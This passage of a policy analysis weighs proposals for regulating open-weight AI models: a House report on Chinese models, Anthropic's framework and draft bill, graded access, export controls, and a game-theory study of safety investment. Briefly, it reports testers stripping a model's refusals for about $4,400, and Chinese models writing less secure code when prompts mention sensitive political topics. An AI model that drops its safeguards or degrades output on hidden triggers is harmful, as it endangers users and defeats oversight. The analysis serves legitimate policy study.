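The dispute returned to Congress on 20 November, when the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into how American companies use Chinese open-weight models. The committees concluded that such models were already widespread and often hard to trace (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026).

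The chairmen took three companies as examples. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), by a small news site that read about the first 20 of the report's 50 pages, gives these details:

- Airbnb's customised Qwen models support an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and a system that summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
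- DoorDash has made more than trivial use of 25 Chinese model families, counting any that cost at least $5,000 to run.
- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its programming tool Cursor, on a model from Moonshot. The public learned of this only after an independent developer identified it.

In the pages Bot Mutiny read, the chairmen did not accuse the companies of breaking any law. DoorDash's figure is also less dramatic than it sounds, because the total would be $125,000 if each family cost only the $5,000 minimum. More broadly, Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads on the leading site for open models. In the ranking the chairmen used, the best American open model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

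The chairmen's main comparison is with Huawei and ZTE, Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. American carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen fear that AI models will be even harder to remove, because companies can rename them and build them into other products.

DoorDash's evidence supports only part of this. The company said that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models almost immediately for most other uses. Unlike replacing equipment on a tower, replacing a model requires no physical work. Finding out where a model is used can be harder than replacing it, as the Cursor case shows. A federal contractor might ban Chinese models in good faith while its programmers used one through Cursor every day.

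The report also describes a danger that Amodei's argument about criminals leaves out. Researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. A legitimate American business could therefore harm itself or its customers by using such a model, even if no outside attacker had touched it. Testing is needed to show whether this happens often enough to matter and whether American models have similar faults.

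The report provides stronger evidence that misuse by attackers is a danger than that a ban would reduce it. Testers cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. The chairmen also cite press accounts of break-ins at several large South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool that ran at least partly on a DeepSeek model. A rule against DoorDash or Airbnb using DeepSeek would not have protected those banks.

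The chairmen base their distillation accusation on an advisory of 8 September from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency. The agencies assessed that six leading Chinese developers had run industrial-scale campaigns against American models, probably with their government's knowledge. This is firmer support for the accusation than officials had offered in July. The report also repeats a *Forbes* estimate that American data companies earn about $500 million a year by selling training data to Chinese laboratories.

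*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the main items among the chairmen's 12 recommendations. The chairmen want an American open-weight initiative, a standard for recording where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. They also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically and bar them from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with narrow waivers for the federal uses.

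This is much milder than the general ban officials considered in July, and Airbnb could keep using Qwen. The disclosure measures are the easiest to justify because they cost little compared with replacing a model, and because every other restriction depends on them. The bar on federal use is suitable for protecting government systems, but it is based on a model's country of origin, so a Chinese model that had passed thorough tests would need a waiver while an untested American one would not.

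Parts of this programme were already before Congress. Lawmakers from both parties introduced a bill in 2025 to block Chinese AI from federal agencies, according to AP's *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies*. A bill that advanced in September 2026 would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The chairmen's report has no legal force, so its restrictions would need a new law or action by the administration.

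## Proposals for rules that cover open and closed models

The House chairmen's restrictions depend on a model's country of origin, while other proposals depend on what a model can do, how its developer releases it or how much the government knows about it. Five of these other proposals, published between July 2025 and October 2026, are detailed enough to judge by the same three-part test of proportionality.

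A hypothetical case shows how the proposals differ. An American start-up with $20 million in annual revenue trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is half the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a twentieth of California's. At $2 per processor-hour, the computing costs about $8 million. A week before the start-up plans to publish the weights, the model beats every open-weight model on a hacking test.

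### Anthropic's framework and the leaked bill

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposes duties for developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. California's SB 53 largely exempts rich developers that give their models away, but the framework's spending test would cover them. The framework has no separate rule for open weights.

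A covered developer would test its models for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. It would publish the results when it released a model and report on its overall risks every six months. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted reports, examine the most capable models and publish any disagreement. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

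Anthropic leaves open how the government should stop a dangerous model. One option is an agency that could act if a developer skipped a required step or if an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could fine the developer, bar it from releasing further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Lawmakers could limit these powers by requiring the agency to go to court.

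The duties suit large closed developers, which can afford them and already do much of the required work, but they suit open-weight models less well. As in the Massachusetts proposal, evaluations follow a regular schedule, so one may come only after the weights are published, which is too late. The agency would also judge a model with its "active safeguards" in place, but users of an open model can remove them. Requiring an outside evaluation of the model without its safeguards before any release of weights would fix both problems.

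A milder alternative is to rely on voluntary commitments. In October the White House and several leading companies released one, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes it as a path towards self-regulation but says it leaves questions unanswered. A voluntary commitment binds only the companies that make it, so it can't replace a rule for a developer that prefers to take the risk.

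That same month, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, but not on terms that depended on the result.

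The word "imminent" makes the bill much weaker than the framework, especially for open weights. Someone who downloads a model to help make a biological weapon may need a year to gather materials and learn the techniques, so the government would struggle to show before release that harm was imminent. By the time it could, blocking the model would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

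Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He argues that the draft might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. The June order against Fable supports his argument, because the government did not need a court to issue it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the draft would require the government to prove the danger to a court.

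Developers also have reason to want a court involved, because under the Fable order the government withdrew a product for 19 days without publishing its criteria. The framework has a better compromise. The agency could act at once against an imminent catastrophe, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Extending this to any serious risk from an unpublished open-weight model would give the government time to act before the release and the developer a prompt hearing.

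Anthropic said in October that the draft represented the framework's proposals, and later promised to revise the draft. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, Dario Amodei said on 7 December that staff had written the text after requests from congressional offices and had gone further than intended, and that he had not read it. The framework may therefore better reflect what Anthropic's leaders want, but the company's representatives took the draft to Congress.

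### Open weights in exchange for an antitrust exemption

*An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, published in October 2026 by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes a way to increase the supply of tested American open models. Leading American developers have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against distillation and other security threats. The proposal would grant the safe harbour to any developer that agreed to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

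Businesses could then plan around American releases, which are now irregular, and hosting companies would compete to offer the models cheaply. If the plan worked, it would draw some customers back from lightly tested foreign models to evaluated American ones. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, likewise wants the government to make safer American open models a national priority, and warns that China will otherwise dominate the use of open models worldwide.

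The exchange works only if developers value the exemption enough to give up some control of their models. Lawyers disagree about how much developers need it. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate security work. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. If Miller is right, few developers would give up much control for the exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse. On their view, the public would be accepting weaker competition at the frontier in return for open models. Government grants of computing power to open-weight developers might increase the supply of open models without weakening competition.

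A fixed release schedule also puts pressure on the evaluation. If a model fails shortly before its release date, the developer faces breaking its commitment and will want a second evaluation. The schedule should therefore allow delays without penalty when a model fails its test.

Publishing only older models would limit the danger. An American model less capable than the best open Chinese one would add little to what attackers could already download, unless it was unusually good at something dangerous or much easier to run.

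### Access that widens with evidence of safety

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels propose that evidence of each model's safety should determine how openly it is released. Government safety institutes, such as Britain's AISI, would set the risk thresholds and testing methods. A developer could present a safety case, a structured argument based on test results and other evidence that a release is safe enough.

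Most models could still be open to everyone. If a frontier model exceeded a threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer could limit downloads to vetted researchers, much as UK Biobank checks scientists before sharing health data. It could also let people experiment with the model in a sandbox without giving them the weights. Some models might be too dangerous to release openly in any form. According to SmarterX, the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab has published a similar plan that starts with monitored online access and widens it only if the evidence supports it.

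This design does best on necessity because it offers several milder measures before a ban. Vetted downloads are its weak point, because a single leak can make a restricted release public. In February 2023 Meta gave the first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. Sandboxes avoid this problem, but a developer must pay to run them, and a small company would probably need a shared public facility.

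The thresholds do not yet exist, and experts may disagree about where to put them. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on AI and biological weapons, one from the US National Academies and one from RAND. Both found that attackers still needed considerable expertise, but the reports covered different kinds of AI and differed greatly in urgency. A regulator who relied on the National Academies report might only monitor developments, while one who relied on the RAND report might restrict a release.

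Different national thresholds would also encourage developers to publish from the most lenient country. Özcan and colleagues give an example involving companies. In May 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with weapons, while DeepSeek published an update to R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. General benchmarks do not measure weapons risk, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but there was no common test to check this.

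### Export controls at chokepoints

A developer abroad can ignore all these release conditions. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that export controls cannot restore a developer's control over published weights but argues that they can still work at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is something that many people need and few can supply. American export rules generally exclude technology that is already public, so a control must apply before publication or to something other than the weights.

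Advanced chips are the clearest example of a chokepoint. Anthropic argues that because China's chip production is limited, chip controls hamper training itself and so work even against developers outside the reach of American law. The Commerce Department decides who gets a licence and does not need the developer's cooperation. Online access to a model is a weaker chokepoint. The June order treated such access as an export, a classification that is open to legal challenge, and a customer who loses access can switch to another model.

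Chip controls hurt careful and careless developers alike, so they are poorly targeted at dangerous releases. The government could make them milder and more useful by attaching conditions to licences. For example, a foreign developer might get access to advanced chips in a supervised data centre if it agreed to outside tests before publishing weights. That would give it a reason to comply with a rule that American courts cannot enforce against it.

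Such an offer would also help the developer build stronger models, which conflicts with the aim of preserving an American lead, so a government has to decide which aim matters more. As Chinese chips improved, the offer would lose its leverage and the controls would shift some demand to Chinese suppliers.

### Building the government's capacity first

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid heavy rules for now and spend almost without limit on preparing to regulate. They argue that AI could transform the economy within ten years, that nobody can predict exactly which dangers it will bring, and that a competent regulator takes years to build. Governments that wait for clear evidence before preparing would therefore start too late, while detailed rules written today might address the wrong problem.

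Their programme would start by having developers publish some facts about their safety work and report more sensitive ones to the government. Auditors would later check both. The law would protect employees who warned an agency about a serious danger, even if their employer had broken no law. SB 53's protection covers only staff responsible for assessing or managing catastrophic risks, so it may not cover an engineer in another team. Governments would also pay for more model testing and write conditional rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs.

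The burden would be small. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. The estimate excludes the work of preparing the information, but the leading companies already do much of that.

They also want regulators, not legislatures, to define which models a law covers, since a regulator can update a definition faster. Their example is SB 1047's $100 million cost threshold, which would have missed DeepSeek's R1 months later. The bill's compute threshold would have missed it too. A regulator with the power to change both thresholds could have responded without a new law. But changeable thresholds would give less certainty to small companies, which the fixed cost threshold was probably meant to reassure.

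Winter and Bullock argue against stricter rules on the grounds of displacement, saying that research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states. Their own programme would displace very little, but it depends on the government having time to react, and open weights can remove that time. If the first clear sign of danger is a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, the government can no longer prevent its release. Keeping options open is therefore a reason to impose one early burden, a test before publishing the weights of a capable model.

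### What happens to the start-up's model

The table shows how each design would apply to the hypothetical hacking model, first if its developer is in the United States and then if the developer is abroad and ignores the rule.

| Design | Developer in the United States | Developer abroad, ignoring the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | No duties, because the company and its model are too small | No effect on the release |
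| Manhattan Institute's exchange | Free to publish unless it wants the antitrust exemption | No effect on the release, but American models may attract some users |
| Özcan and colleagues' graded access | Restricted access, if someone requires the test | No effect on the release |
| Export controls | Free to publish unless officials find the model and act first | May lack chips, but needs few of them |
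| Winter and Bullock's programme | Restrictions, if the regulator has already made a high hacking score a trigger | Earlier warning, but no power to stop the release |

Anthropic says that a capability threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train. To cover this start-up, lawmakers would also have to waive the revenue and spending conditions. Under the leaked bill, even a covered developer could probably publish such a model, since a high score is evidence of what the model can do, not of an imminent attack.

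A cheap hacking test for anyone about to publish a capable model would solve the domestic problem. If it cost $20,000, an invented figure, it would add 0.25% to the start-up's computing bill. Most small developers would take only this test, because only a high score would lead to costlier ones, following the stepwise method proposed for EU evaluations. If the start-up's model scored high, the start-up might delay publication by a few months while defenders used the model, or release a version without the hacking ability.

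None of the designs reliably stops the foreign developer. The second half of Anthropic's framework is more useful because it tries to make attacks harder whatever model the attacker uses. It would fund the national cybersecurity agency to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws, each in less than seven days. Engineers would help water utilities, school districts and regional hospitals install fixes. Companies that make DNA to order would have to check for dangerous sequences and verify the customers who order them. These measures displace almost no risk, since attackers gain nothing by switching to a foreign model. However, they cost public money and take years, and the start-up's model could be online next week.

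### Rules for model makers and for companies that build on their models

Some opponents of model rules would regulate only the uses of AI. A hospital supplier would then have to make its product safe, while the company that trained the underlying model would have no duties. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025; published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026) uses game theory to study how this affects the model maker.

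Their model makes several assumptions:

- The model maker invests in safety first, knowing the rules. The application company then adds to that safety but cannot reduce it.
- The two companies divide the revenue in shares they have agreed in advance.
- Customers pay more for a safer product, and each further improvement costs more than the last.
- Both companies obey the legal minimum or leave the market.

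In the simplest version, safety is a single number. If the companies split revenue equally, their profits are

$$\text{model maker's profit} = \tfrac{1}{2}s - m^2$$

$$\text{application company's profit} = \tfrac{1}{2}s - (s-m)^2$$

where *s* is the safety of the finished product and *m* is the part the model maker contributes. The table works through the paper's example for this equal split and adds a strict rule for the application company alone.

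| Minimum safety required | Model maker adds | Application company adds | Final safety | Model maker's profit | Application company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 from the application company | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 1 from the application company | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 from the model maker and 1 from the application company | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

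The weak rule in the second row makes the product less safe, even though the product was already safer than the rule requires. Under the rule, the model maker knows that its partner must reach 0.49 regardless, so it invests nothing, saving 0.0625 in costs and losing only 0.005 in revenue. The application company does almost twice as much work, but this doesn't make up for the model maker's lost investment.

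*Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, a Fast Company Middle East article by one of the researchers, compares this to making restaurants inspect every ingredient without regulating their suppliers. The suppliers may then relax their own checks.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak downstream rule has this effect whenever both companies receive part of the revenue. A minimum at or above the unregulated level can't reduce safety, but the third row shows which company bears the cost if the minimum applies only to the application company. With suitable minimums for both, safety doubles and each company earns a third more than without rules. Each would have liked the other to invest more from the start, but neither could trust the other's promise to do so without a law requiring it.

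The result is a good reason to give model makers duties of their own, but it does not show how strict those duties should be, because the units are abstract and the researchers did not measure any existing law. The companies' gains also depend on customers paying for safety. A hospital will pay for fewer errors in its notes, but few customers will pay extra to prevent a stranger from making a weapon. Rules for catastrophic risks may therefore cost both companies money and still be worthwhile.

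The analysis only partly applies to open-weight models. A developer that gives its model away receives no share of the application company's revenue, so a weak rule has little investment to discourage. The analysis also assumes that safeguards can't be removed, but someone who downloads the weights can remove them. It applies better to an honest business that buys access to a closed model than to a criminal who downloads an open one.

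If a country's businesses rely on foreign models and it cannot regulate the model maker, it can only set downstream rules, and its own companies bear the cost. To get the result in the last row, it needs the model maker's government to set a minimum too.

### Why a common minimum reduces displacement

Displacement requires somewhere less regulated to go. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American rule removes 100 units of risk, and 40 units reappear abroad, 30 through Chinese developers and 10 through others. If China then adopts the same minimum, the 30 units can no longer move there. Some of that activity may go to third countries instead, adding perhaps 5 units. The displacement rate falls from 40% to

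$$\frac{10 + 5}{100} = 15\%$$

A common minimum also weakens the commercial objection. If American and Chinese developers must all spend a month on tests before release, the tests don't put any of them a month behind the others. Conversely, Abiri argues that countries that drop their safeguards to win a race create a danger they all share.

The agreement could start with few members. The United States and China together have about nine-tenths of the world's AI supercomputing performance, so they could cover nearly all developers of frontier models. The agreement would work less well for cheap models, because a developer in almost any country could find the $8 million for the start-up's model. A common minimum can therefore delay the spread of a new ability until it becomes cheap to reproduce, and defenders most need to have finished their repairs by then.

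The countries could pass different laws, but they would need to use the same tests, agree on what counts as failure and enforce the result. A shared compute threshold achieves little by itself. China's proposed export controls and California's SB 53 both use 10^26 FLOP, but China would license open release almost automatically, and California does not forbid the open release of a dangerous model.

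Compliance is easier to check for open weights than for closed models in one respect, because any government can test a published model. Governments could require developers to offer a model online for a month before publishing its weights, so that violations can be found before they become permanent. Moonshot and Z.ai have already released models in that order. Özcan and colleagues want the international network of safety institutes to develop common methods, though they note that its members have different priorities. Singapore's institute, for instance, has focused more on applications than on frontier models.

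China and the United States have agreed on a narrow AI risk before. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. President Trump hosted Xi in Washington for a summit that opened on 24 September 2026. Hedlin wrote that day that many policymakers were thinking about AI safety, but that what to do about open-weight models had received surprisingly little attention.

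A general commitment to safe AI would do little about displacement, because a developer could honour it without changing any of its releases. An agreement to test every frontier model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and to withhold the weights of any that failed, would do much more. Neither country gains from making such help freely available, and each could test the other's published models to check that it had complied.
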